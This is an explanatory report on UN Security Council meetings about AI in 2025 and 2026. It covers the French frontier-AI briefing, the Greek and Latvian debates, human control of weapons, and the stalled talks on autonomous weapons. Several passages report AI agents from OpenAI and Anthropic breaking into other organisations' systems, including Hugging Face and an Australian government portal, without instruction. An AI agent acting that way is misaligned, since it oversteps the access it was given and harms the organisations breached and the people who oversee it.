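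Small island states were more hopeful about AI, though they also had fears. The foreign minister of the Maldives, Abdulla Khalil, said it could free his country from "the trap of smallness", since code and computing could give a small state abilities that used to require a large population. He mentioned tutoring software where teachers are scarce, help with diagnosis for overstretched doctors, and computer models of the islands for studying climate risks. He wanted a scheme to give small islands access to computing power, safe models and cheap finance. Trinidad and Tobago was more worried about military AI, because a small state depends on others following the rules.

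Governments with very different aims raised concerns about exclusion from AI. Lee warned that a "silicon curtain" might divide the world if countries were unprepared for AI. Belarus's foreign minister used almost the same image to accuse the West of shutting other countries out to gain a military advantage. Venezuela also demanded cooperation without sanctions. Support for "equal access" is therefore broad, but these governments may not agree on a text.

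Most of the remedies also lay outside the Council's powers. It can't pay for data centres or train engineers, and few of the speakers who raised access asked it to. It could make sure that poorer countries have a say before it adopts any rules on AI, as Kenya and the Maldives wanted rule-makers in general to do.

### More speakers and a wider range of requests

A foreign secretary chaired the July 2023 meeting, and eighteen people spoke. Blinken's meeting was at a similar level. More than eighty people spoke at the South Korean debate, including at least nine heads of state or government. Iceland's foreign minister spoke on behalf of all five Nordic countries.

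The increase was partly because the leaders were already in New York and the debate was open to every state. The permanent members also sent less senior representatives than the totals suggest. Britain sent its deputy prime minister and China a vice-minister, and none of the five sent its head of state or government.

The requests to the Council became more precise over the same period. In 2023 the only new step requested that the Council could have taken by itself was Zeng's working group. Two years later, five states proposed briefings, an expert group, red lines, sanctions and a text modelled on resolution 1540. Only one of the five, Slovenia, had a seat on the Council, and its term ended three months later. The meeting closed without a decision on any of the proposals.

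Some of the other speakers would soon have a vote on the Council. Latvia, already elected for 2026 and 2027, promised to continue South Korea's work and "bring this matter forward as an urgent issue of peace and security". Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal and Trinidad and Tobago, which join the Council in January 2027, also spoke, and the Kyrgyz president used his speech to campaign for a seat.

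## What happened at the Council's meetings on AI and technology in late 2026?

Three Council presidencies in a row held meetings on technology in the autumn of 2026. France held a briefing on the dangers of frontier AI on 23 September, Greece held an open debate on technology and maritime security on 29 October, and Latvia held one on technology and conflict resolution on 24 November. The French meeting was the most unusual because the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic warned governments about the kind of product their companies sell.

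AI also came up on 11 September, when the Council held a counter-terrorism briefing to mark 25 years since the 9/11 attacks. One planned theme was militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit members and prepare attacks. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members had prepared their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks were reportedly tense, with disputes over several points, including the wording on new technology.

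### Why France called the meeting

On 14 September, a French diplomatic source said that the French meeting would probably take place the following week, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). The Council met nine days later, on 23 September. It was the Council's 10,228th meeting, according to the official schedule cited in 红星新闻's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026).

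Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, took the chair. He explained his reasons five weeks later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the journal Le Grand Continent. He wrote that AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. One victim was Hugging Face, which developers use to share AI models and which Barrot described as Franco-American. He thought it naive to assume that governments had heard of every such incident.

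This explains the timing, but a break-in at a company is normally a matter for the police. According to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. France therefore justified the meeting partly by the risk of misuse, although the incidents that prompted it were cases of loss of control that did not begin with anyone intending to attack Hugging Face.

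France set four questions, which ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) listed on the morning of the meeting:

- What risks do rapid advances in AI pose to world peace?
- How should states and other actors respond?
- Which diplomatic and confidence-building measures could contain the threats?
- How can anyone evaluate and verify AI models as fast as companies develop them?

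South Korea had asked a year earlier what the Council itself might do about AI. France did not ask this directly in any of its questions. France's fourth question was more technical than anything in the British or South Korean notes, and suited a panel of people who build or study these systems.

### Did the Chinese companies take part?

The day before the meeting, Reuters cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek would be one of the briefers (*DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, published in The Straits Times). One source said that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms, including Moonshot, had received invitations, but that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to come and arrangements could still change at the last minute. On the day of the meeting, Zhang (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China's AI firms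 DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, still expected both companies to speak.

The two Chinese companies almost certainly did not address the Council. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from New York by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists four invited speakers: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua is very unlikely to have left out two Chinese companies that had just spoken. It is unclear why the plan changed. Barrot wrote that he had decided to "convoquer" (summon) Altman and Amodei, but the Council can only invite private individuals, and a company that stays away faces no penalty.

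The three companies the Council heard from were all based in the United States, so it did not learn whether their main competitors, in China, shared their fears. Reuters had found the heads of China's leading AI developers largely silent on loss of control. Guterres was not among the four briefers either, although he had spoken at the Council's meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### What the four briefers asked for

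Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. His main proposal was that no person, company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before they trained it, and again before they released it. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and to require liability insurance.

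The insurance requirement would give private insurers a reason to inspect AI companies, because they would have to pay if they misjudged the danger. But it works best for losses an insurer can afford. In nuclear power, which Bengio used as his comparison, many countries cap what an operator has to pay, and the state may cover part of the rest. Insurance could push companies to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't do the same for the catastrophes that worried Bengio most.

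Bengio also asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and joint work on AI that is "safe by design, guaranteed by international agreements". He accused the companies of having no convincing technical solution, and acknowledged that his own was unfinished, saying he was "working toward that goal". Until a solution exists, an agreement requiring safety by design would in practice ban the most dangerous systems. That is consistent with the rest of his speech, but is a much larger request than "safe by design" suggests.

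Altman was the only one of the three executives in the chamber; the others appeared by video. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three things he wanted from governments:

- common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how risky they are
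- fast and accurate ways to report and classify incidents
- secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new weaknesses and threats

Altman feared concentrated power as well as loss of control. He told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on others, and that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". He and Bengio agreed that developers bear the burden of proof. Bengio was more specific about who should judge that proof. He wanted independent experts and a licence that a government could refuse.

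Amodei gave the Council the shortest timetable. He said AI had gone in four years from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at Anthropic. He thought another year or two of progress, perhaps less, could produce the equivalent of a country of geniuses in data centres, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. He said misuse (such as terrorists making biological weapons) and loss of control were dangers serious enough for the Council, not only for economics or technology ministries.

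According to Xinhua, he made three groups of proposals. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier AI and verify each other's commitments. The third was common global standards for testing models, combined with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter for global security. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* mentions only the ban and the testing standards, while Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes his request for standards that cover both misuse and loss of control. These shorter reports do not contradict Xinhua's, which is the source for the verification and notification proposals.

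The ban on biological weapons looks like the easiest of these to agree on, largely because states have already accepted most of it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 covers terrorists and other non-state groups. A new text would add something only if it obliged governments to make AI companies prevent their models from helping anyone develop such weapons. But it would then regulate the companies, and might be too broad to win everyone's support.

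Verification is harder, and without it an ambitious agreement between rivals is unlikely to last. Bengio had told the Council in 2025 that states that distrust each other would need technical ways to check compliance. In 2026 he spoke of fragile trust but did not mention verification again, though Amodei did. Anthropic's position had also developed since Jack Clark's 2023 speech, which called for governments to learn how to test AI systems. Amodei wanted them to adopt common tests and to check whether other governments were keeping their promises.

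Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been attacked, was the least alarmed by AI itself. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He told the Council that the company had used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American ones had more restrictions. He concluded that the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI. He said attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries might keep the strongest ones to themselves.

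He wanted companies to disclose more, including a duty to share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI, as Yann LeCun had in 2024. He warned against decisions based on fear and complained about coverage that portrays AI as human or uses images from science fiction. Barrot, the chairman, nevertheless compared the state of AI to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the start of the atomic age.

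Delangue's argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where a defender can use an AI model to find and close a weakness within hours. It is weaker for Amodei's example of a model that helps someone design a pathogen. The same model also helps researchers work on a vaccine, but testing and producing the vaccine takes much longer than patching a server, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Delangue has a commercial interest, since Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Altman and Amodei have one too, because OpenAI and Anthropic can probably afford demanding tests more easily than smaller competitors.

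### Who should hear about an incident?

All four briefers wanted better incident reporting, which was the closest they came to a joint request, but they differed on what companies should report and to whom. Bengio wanted developers to report every security incident, while Amodei proposed a notification system for those significant to global security. Altman wanted secure channels for governments and selected experts, while Delangue wanted the wider community to learn from full traces. A full trace could show other attackers how an agent got in, which is a reason for Altman's secure channels. But if only governments and a few experts see it, most people who run similar systems can't learn from it.

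On the same day, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, announced in New York that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics. Asharq Al-Awsat dates the entry to 18 July and Reuters to June. The Australian government said that the agent had not reached personal information. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least seven weeks after the entry, and Albanese criticised the delay.

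Bengio's rule would cover this case, but Amodei's might not, because few people would call a break-in at a statistics portal a matter of global security. Delangue's would let outside researchers study what the agent had done. Albanese objected to how long OpenAI took, so a duty to report would have met his complaint only if it included a deadline.

The Center on International Cooperation notes that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents outside the Council during the same period. Two countries can agree between themselves on who calls whom, but a system for all UN members first needs the common definition that Bengio asked for.

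### Is the race between companies a choice?

In his speech, Bengio disputed AI companies' frequent claim that they can't slow down because their rivals would overtake them. He called the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He spoke before Altman and Amodei, so he was answering what companies had said elsewhere.

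Their speeches then gave him some support, because a company that has slowed down alone, or promises to, cannot also claim that competition leaves it no choice. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe.

Amodei made the more limited claim that managing these risks was too big a task for any one company, whatever Anthropic did. This is compatible with Bengio's statement, because a company can be free to slow down but unable to end the race by doing so.

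In an example with invented numbers, two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, the danger grows and each gets 1. If only one races, it wins the market and gets 4, while the cautious one gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3 and nobody has forced either of them.

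Bengio also said that "everyone loses" in this race, which would change the example if he is right. Suppose an AI system that escapes control would hurt its own maker so badly that racing alone is worth only 2. A company would then do best to slow down if it expects its rival to slow down, and to race otherwise. The companies would need proof of each other's restraint more than they would need punishment, and Amodei's verification proposal is meant to provide such proof between states. Which version is more realistic depends on how likely executives think a disaster is and how much of the harm would fall on their own company.

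Bengio's account gives too little weight to governments. The day before the meeting, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The Straits Times reported that Chinese state media had dismissed calls for a slowdown as a way to preserve American dominance. Neither government was asking its companies to wait for the other country's companies. Competition law may be another obstacle, because regulators can treat rivals that agree to develop products more slowly as a cartel. This is presumably why Amodei's proposal for common safety standards, made earlier that month, included antitrust exemptions, as ABC Color noted.

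Bengio didn't rely on the companies' restraint either. Right after saying "They can", he added that "we shouldn't count on it". His proposed licence would apply to every developer in a country, so a cautious company would not lose ground to reckless domestic competitors, though it might still lose ground to foreign ones. Bengio and the two executives therefore agree that governments should set common rules. What a company owes the public before those rules exist remains an open question.

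Bengio has the better argument here. If one company slows down, the race continues with one fewer company taking the risk. Companies usually object that someone less careful would take the lead. This assumes that the leading companies are the careful ones, but the incidents that led France to call the meeting involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How the French meeting ended

RMF24 reported that the meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. No briefer was reported to have asked for a Council resolution. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments could not ignore the executives' warnings "because they are right", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science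 adviser, answered that such fears did not justify a global regulatory scheme.

Barrot wrote afterwards that the meeting was the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which would take time but was "irreversible". The Council's programme only weakly supports his claim. The next two presidencies both returned to technology, but chose subjects closer to the Council's usual work than the safety of frontier models is.

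### Greece: technology and maritime security

Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, had urged the Council in 2025 to govern AI. When Greece held the presidency, he chaired a debate on a much narrower subject, "Emerging technologies and maritime security: implications for peace and security". Greek owners control one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and the Council has dealt with attacks on shipping for years, including piracy off Somalia and Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. The Council could discuss drone attacks on cargo ships without first settling whether AI in general belongs on its agenda.

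Greece announced three briefers, whom the Egyptian outlet El Balad listed on the day: Earle Courtenay Rattray, the head of Guterres's office; Fareed Zakaria, a journalist and author; and Michael Bletsas, the head of Greece's national cybersecurity authority. France had mostly invited people who make technology, while Greece's choice of a diplomat, a commentator and a security official suited a debate about how people use it.

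The Greek concept note covered uncrewed aircraft and vessels, advanced sensors and cyber tools as well as AI. Its central concern was that, as these technologies become cheaper and easier to get, armed groups with little conventional military strength may be able to disrupt shipping on a large scale, affecting food and energy supplies far from the attack. For example, a group without a navy could damage a tanker with a small uncrewed boat, and insurers might then raise their rates for every ship on the route.

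The note also covered how the same tools could help protect ships. AI that analyses satellite images can pick out a vessel that has switched off its tracking signal or is loitering over an undersea cable. Greece wanted to discuss this kind of early warning, and how to protect ports, navigation systems and cables from cyberattacks. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so the planned discussion included how they could share information with governments and with regional and international organisations.

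El Balad expected disagreement over the Council's role. Russia had reservations about treating AI broadly as Council business, and China opposed a larger role for the Council in certain maritime disputes. Members also differed over freedom of navigation in places such as the Strait of Hormuz and the Black Sea. A narrower subject made it easier to hold the debate, but it also took members back to disputes they already had. (Greece and Latvia had by then announced an informal expert group on technology, peace and security together with eight other members.)

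### Latvia: technology and conflict resolution

Latvia had promised during the South Korean debate to bring AI back to the Council. Latvia's President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired an open debate on 24 November, titled "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". According to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, the discussion was to cover how AI and autonomous and uncrewed systems are changing wars and the ways of ending them. Latvia wanted the debate to consider the use of technology at every stage of a conflict, from early warning, prevention and mediation to peacekeeping and recovery.

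The meeting returned to a subject from Britain's 2023 concept note, the use of AI in the UN's own peace work. Guterres spoke again, in the last weeks of his term. VietnamPlus (2026) reports that he and national representatives said AI could improve early warning, mediation, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians. They also warned that misuse could widen conflicts and spread disinformation, and called for human oversight and respect for international law.

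Most governments could accept these points, partly because they are so general. Vietnam's deputy ambassador, Nguyen Hai Luu, was somewhat more specific. He wanted meaningful human control, risk assessment, transparency and accountability wherever AI contributes to decisions about force and human life. He also wanted the UN to make more use of technology for early warning and mediation, and to help its officials assess situations and make decisions.

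Luu added that technology was only a support and could not replace political dialogue. Software may detect troops gathering near a border days earlier than an analyst would, but the Council can respond only if nine members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes. In 1994, the commander of the UN force in Rwanda warned headquarters of plans for mass killing almost three months before the genocide began, but the warning did not prevent it. Better early warning helps most where governments would have acted if they had known sooner.

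## What do members say about AI in war?

Speakers at the Council's meetings have made five main claims about military AI: it leaves leaders less time to decide, it makes force easier to use, people must decide on every attack, nuclear decisions must stay with humans, and armies are testing the technology in current wars. Hardly anyone disputes the demands for human control, at least in general terms. The claims about time and the use of force are predictions about how governments will behave in a crisis, and speakers have offered little evidence for them.

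### Less time to decide

Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, told the South Korean-led debate in September 2025 that AI "compresses decision time, narrowing the window for diplomacy and de-escalation", according to the United Nations transcript. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, warned at the same meeting of miscalculation and unintended escalation.

Fear of being too slow could lead either side to respond to a false alarm. Software can detect what looks like an attack and recommend a response within seconds. A government that expects its rival to act that fast may fear losing its forces if it waits, so it lets its commanders or its own software react before anyone has had time to check whether the attack is real.

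Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that AI would bring "better, faster decision making" for soldiers and statesmen. He and Asif could both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile is ten minutes away and a leader's staff need six minutes to identify it, which leaves the leader four minutes to decide. Software that identifies the missile in one minute would leave nine. But if the rival uses similar technology to launch strikes that arrive in five minutes, the leader again has four.

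AI therefore gives leaders more time only if their rivals do not use it to attack faster. This may be why the proposed remedies mostly concern contact between rivals. Asif wanted governments to communicate about where AI and nuclear weapons meet, and to avoid giving each other reasons to strike first. In November 2026, Guterres asked for direct channels to prevent miscalculation, according to Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026). Governments can set up such channels without agreeing on which weapons to ban.

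### Does AI make force easier to use?

Nataša Pirc Musar, the president of Slovenia, told the Council in 2025 that AI weapons may make it easier for countries to become involved in conflicts. Asif said AI makes wars "more politically and operationally feasible". A government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, so it may face less opposition at home, and cheap drones also make war less expensive.

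Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it harder to hold back if a crew had died. This example involves a machine replacing a crew, not AI, but much of the argument that AI makes wars easier to start is also about machines replacing crews.

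Asif cited Pakistan's fighting with India in May 2025. He said that for the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions and high-speed, dual-capable cruise missiles against another. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the country under attack may not know which is coming.

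Asif's account comes from one side of the conflict, and it supports less than he claimed. Some loitering munitions home in on radar signals by themselves, while others send video to an operator who picks the target, and he did not say which kind he meant. The uncertainty about a missile's warhead does not depend on AI. Asif also gave no evidence that AI had made either government more willing to fight. The fighting followed an attack that killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied responsibility.

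India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, spoke at Latvia's debate on 24 November 2026 without mentioning the 2025 conflict, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). He said that human judgment must remain central to autonomous weapons and that humans must always bear responsibility for their use. He also warned that incomplete, inaccurate or manipulated data could undermine decisions, a concern close to Pakistan's fear of miscalculation. The two rivals differ more on the remedy, since Asif wanted to prohibit military AI without meaningful human control, while India wanted to deal with autonomous weapons under an existing convention that requires consensus.

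### Who decides on an attack?

Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that machines that select targets and kill without human control are "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. At the first meeting, in 2023, Yi Zeng had asked for human control of every AI-enabled weapon, and many governments have since made similar demands.

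Speakers raise moral and legal concerns about AI in war. Pirc Musar said that soldiers may feel guilt and that civilians can beg them for mercy, whereas an algorithm has no conscience. Speakers also argue that someone must be legally accountable for an unlawful killing. Pirc Musar feared that armies would use autonomous weapons to deflect responsibility. Guterres said the answer must never be "the algorithm did it", and that technology companies may also be legally responsible when their products contribute to violations.

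Governments agree on human control partly because they describe it so differently. All but the last of these demands come from the South Korean debate:

| Speaker | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|
| Guterres | Human control and judgement "in every use of force" |
| Pakistan | A ban on applications without "meaningful human control" |
| Panama | "Effective human intervention" in lethal decisions, and oversight at all critical stages |
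| China | No lethal autonomous weapons that operate "without human intervention" |
| France | No life-or-death decisions by a weapon "operating without any human control" |
| India (November 2026) | Human judgment and oversight at the centre, and human responsibility |

Suppose an officer marks an area and orders fifty drones to attack any tank they find there in the next two hours. The French and Chinese wording might allow the attack, because a person has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. Guterres's wording probably would not, because nobody judges each tank before a drone hits it. Under Panama's wording, whether the attack is allowed depends on which stages count as critical.

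Requiring a person to approve each target would settle this case, but the approval could still be hasty. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers work at once and may have chosen some targets long before. But at such a pace, a rule requiring human decisions would achieve little unless it also covered how much time and information the person needs.

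American and Russian delegates in Geneva spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). A government can therefore support human responsibility in the Security Council while its delegates in Geneva reject a specific duty to check targets.

### Nuclear decisions

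At the debates of 2023, 2025 and 2026, Guterres asked that humans keep control of nuclear weapons. Zeng asked for the same in 2023. Timothy Musa Kabba, the foreign minister of Sierra Leone, warned in 2025 about people having too little say when AI is used in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders.

Members mainly fear that a machine will act on a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the report was wrong, which an automatic response would not have given him the chance to do. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

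No government seems to have told the Council that a machine should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Outside the Council, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. This is probably the firmest agreement on military AI so far, but it covers only the final order. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on AI to warn of an attack, assess it and list possible responses. With only a few minutes to decide, the president might have no way to question any of this information.

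### Wars as testing grounds

At the South Korean debate, Guterres said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for AI-powered targeting and autonomy. Pirc Musar named Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine. Algeria's foreign minister was especially worried about armed forces and security services testing AI in Africa. Guterres repeated his charge about testing grounds in November 2026.

Combat gives a manufacturer things that an exercise cannot, such as footage of real targets, reports of what failed under fire and a record to show buyers. Engineers can use the footage and reports to improve the software during the war. Civilians nearby bear the risk of the software's mistakes without having agreed to it, and armies elsewhere can later buy the improved version.

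There is good evidence that armies use AI to help find targets. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, with huge numbers of casualties. These totals do not show how many people would have died if planners had used older methods. The evidence on weapons that attack by themselves is thinner. Activists say that armies have used drones of this kind in some conflict zones, but not yet widely, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, while manufacturers expect a person to still decide whether to strike.

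Kabba told the Council that there was "a clear lack of empirical data" on how far armed forces use AI in conflicts and what effect it has, and he asked for a worldwide survey. Data is also lacking on the claims about escalation. Armies keep most of the relevant records secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether AI changed a decision.

### Is existing law enough?

Governments broadly agree that existing humanitarian law applies to AI. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These rules cover any weapon, so a commander who sends out a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer may already be breaking them.

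Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons say no new law is needed. The United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, and Britain has also relied on existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post based on reporting by The Guardian. Under this approach, states don't have to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, which new engineering might soon make obsolete.

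The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, thinks existing rules leave a gap. It argues that autonomous weapons, unlike bullets, can be unpredictable. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, which requires knowing roughly what the weapon will hit. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. The ICRC has the better argument, because without a common rule each army decides for itself how much unpredictability is acceptable.

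Some governments also expect AI to make attacks more accurate. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung told the Council that AI was already improving accuracy and precision across the military domain. If he is right, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths, because tired or frightened soldiers also make mistakes. But he gave no figures. "Accuracy" can mean either hitting the chosen target or choosing the right one, and a precise missile will still destroy the wrong house if software misidentified the target.

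A lower error rate may also come with more errors. Suppose a team of analysts picks 10 targets a day and gets one wrong, while a new system picks 200 and gets 5 per cent wrong. The error rate has halved, but the army now attacks ten wrong targets a day instead of one. Whether civilians are safer depends on how many more attacks the army carries out as well as how accurate the software is.

### What happened to the 2026 deadline?

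Governments also disagree about where to negotiate. Russia told the Council in 2025 that talks on military AI belonged in specialised bodies open to more states, mainly the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Russia said even these bodies had not agreed on basic terminology, so moving the subject to the Council was premature. India also prefers the convention, and France promised to keep working in its expert group.

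They have a point, since the convention gives weapons specialists time to negotiate and involves far more states than the Council's fifteen. But it works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement, whereas only five states have a veto in the Council. It has also been slow. Antena 3 reports that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, although it did produce a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

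Guterres told the Council in 2025 that the 2026 deadline he had set in 2023 was for "concluding a legally binding instrument". The Associated Press later described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which would have been much easier to meet. France had already told the Council in 2025 that the expert group's work must continue beyond 2026.

In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A group led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year.

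The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. In September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that diplomats doubted the parties would agree. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Early on 21 November, the parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. An expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

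Accounts of the other opponents differ. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) says American and Israeli opposition also weakened the text, but diplomats quoted by The Guardian said the American delegation had looked for a compromise. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among the states that asked for a negotiating mandate in October, but Antena 3 reports that both opposed a new binding law in November. The two countries may have wanted negotiations but not a binding result, or they may have changed their position before November.

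States will therefore miss Guterres's end-of-2026 deadline for a treaty, and they have not even agreed to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Three days later, Guterres again asked the Council for urgent negotiations, five weeks before he was due to leave office.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the convention, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and a ban without them would not cover some of the armies most able to build autonomous weapons.

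### Could anyone check?

Even if all the military powers joined a treaty, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that attacks without it, because the difference can be entirely in the software. An army could change that software after the inspectors left. Inspectors would have to see the code or the records of actual strikes to be certain, and few armies would show either to a possible enemy.

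A more modest treaty could require armies to keep protected logs of who approved each strike and what information that person had. Investigators could open the logs after an alleged war crime. The requirement would fit what governments already accept about human responsibility, and would make it harder for an officer to blame the algorithm. But it would not stop an army from switching off the approval step during a war.

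## What do members and briefers say about misuse and loss of control?

The Council found misuse easier to discuss than loss of control, because its members already deal with terrorists and hostile governments. Loss of control involves no such adversary, and few members said much about it before the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to.

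Speakers have concentrated on the misuse of AI for biological weapons, cyberattacks, terrorist recruitment and disinformation. They have offered the least evidence on biological weapons, which could do the most damage.

### Biological weapons

Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September 2025 that AI could lower the barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used bioterrorism as his main example of misuse. Xinhua reported that in the same speech he illustrated AI's benefits with a molecular machine whose discovery Anthropic had just announced and which he said might be a new gene-editing mechanism. The danger is hard to remove because the biological capabilities that make a model useful in medicine may also help terrorists.

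Bengio and Amodei were arguing about a future risk. Bengio did not describe a case in which anyone had used AI to make such a weapon, and neither did Amodei in the published accounts of his speech. Their argument depends on how far a lack of expertise holds terrorists back. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and some trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and hurt nobody, because it had used a harmless strain. Expert advice might have corrected that mistake, but advice alone would not have solved the sect's problems with equipment and production.

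### Cyberattacks

António Guterres said at the 2025 debate that AI-enabled attacks can disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure "in minutes", and Bengio added that criminals and others were already using AI in this way. According to the United Nations summary, the Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, said that Poland had recorded more than 100,000 confirmed cyber incidents in 2024, and he blamed mainly Russia. The figure does not show how many of the incidents involved AI, and Nawrocki used it to argue that AI could be Poland's "shield".

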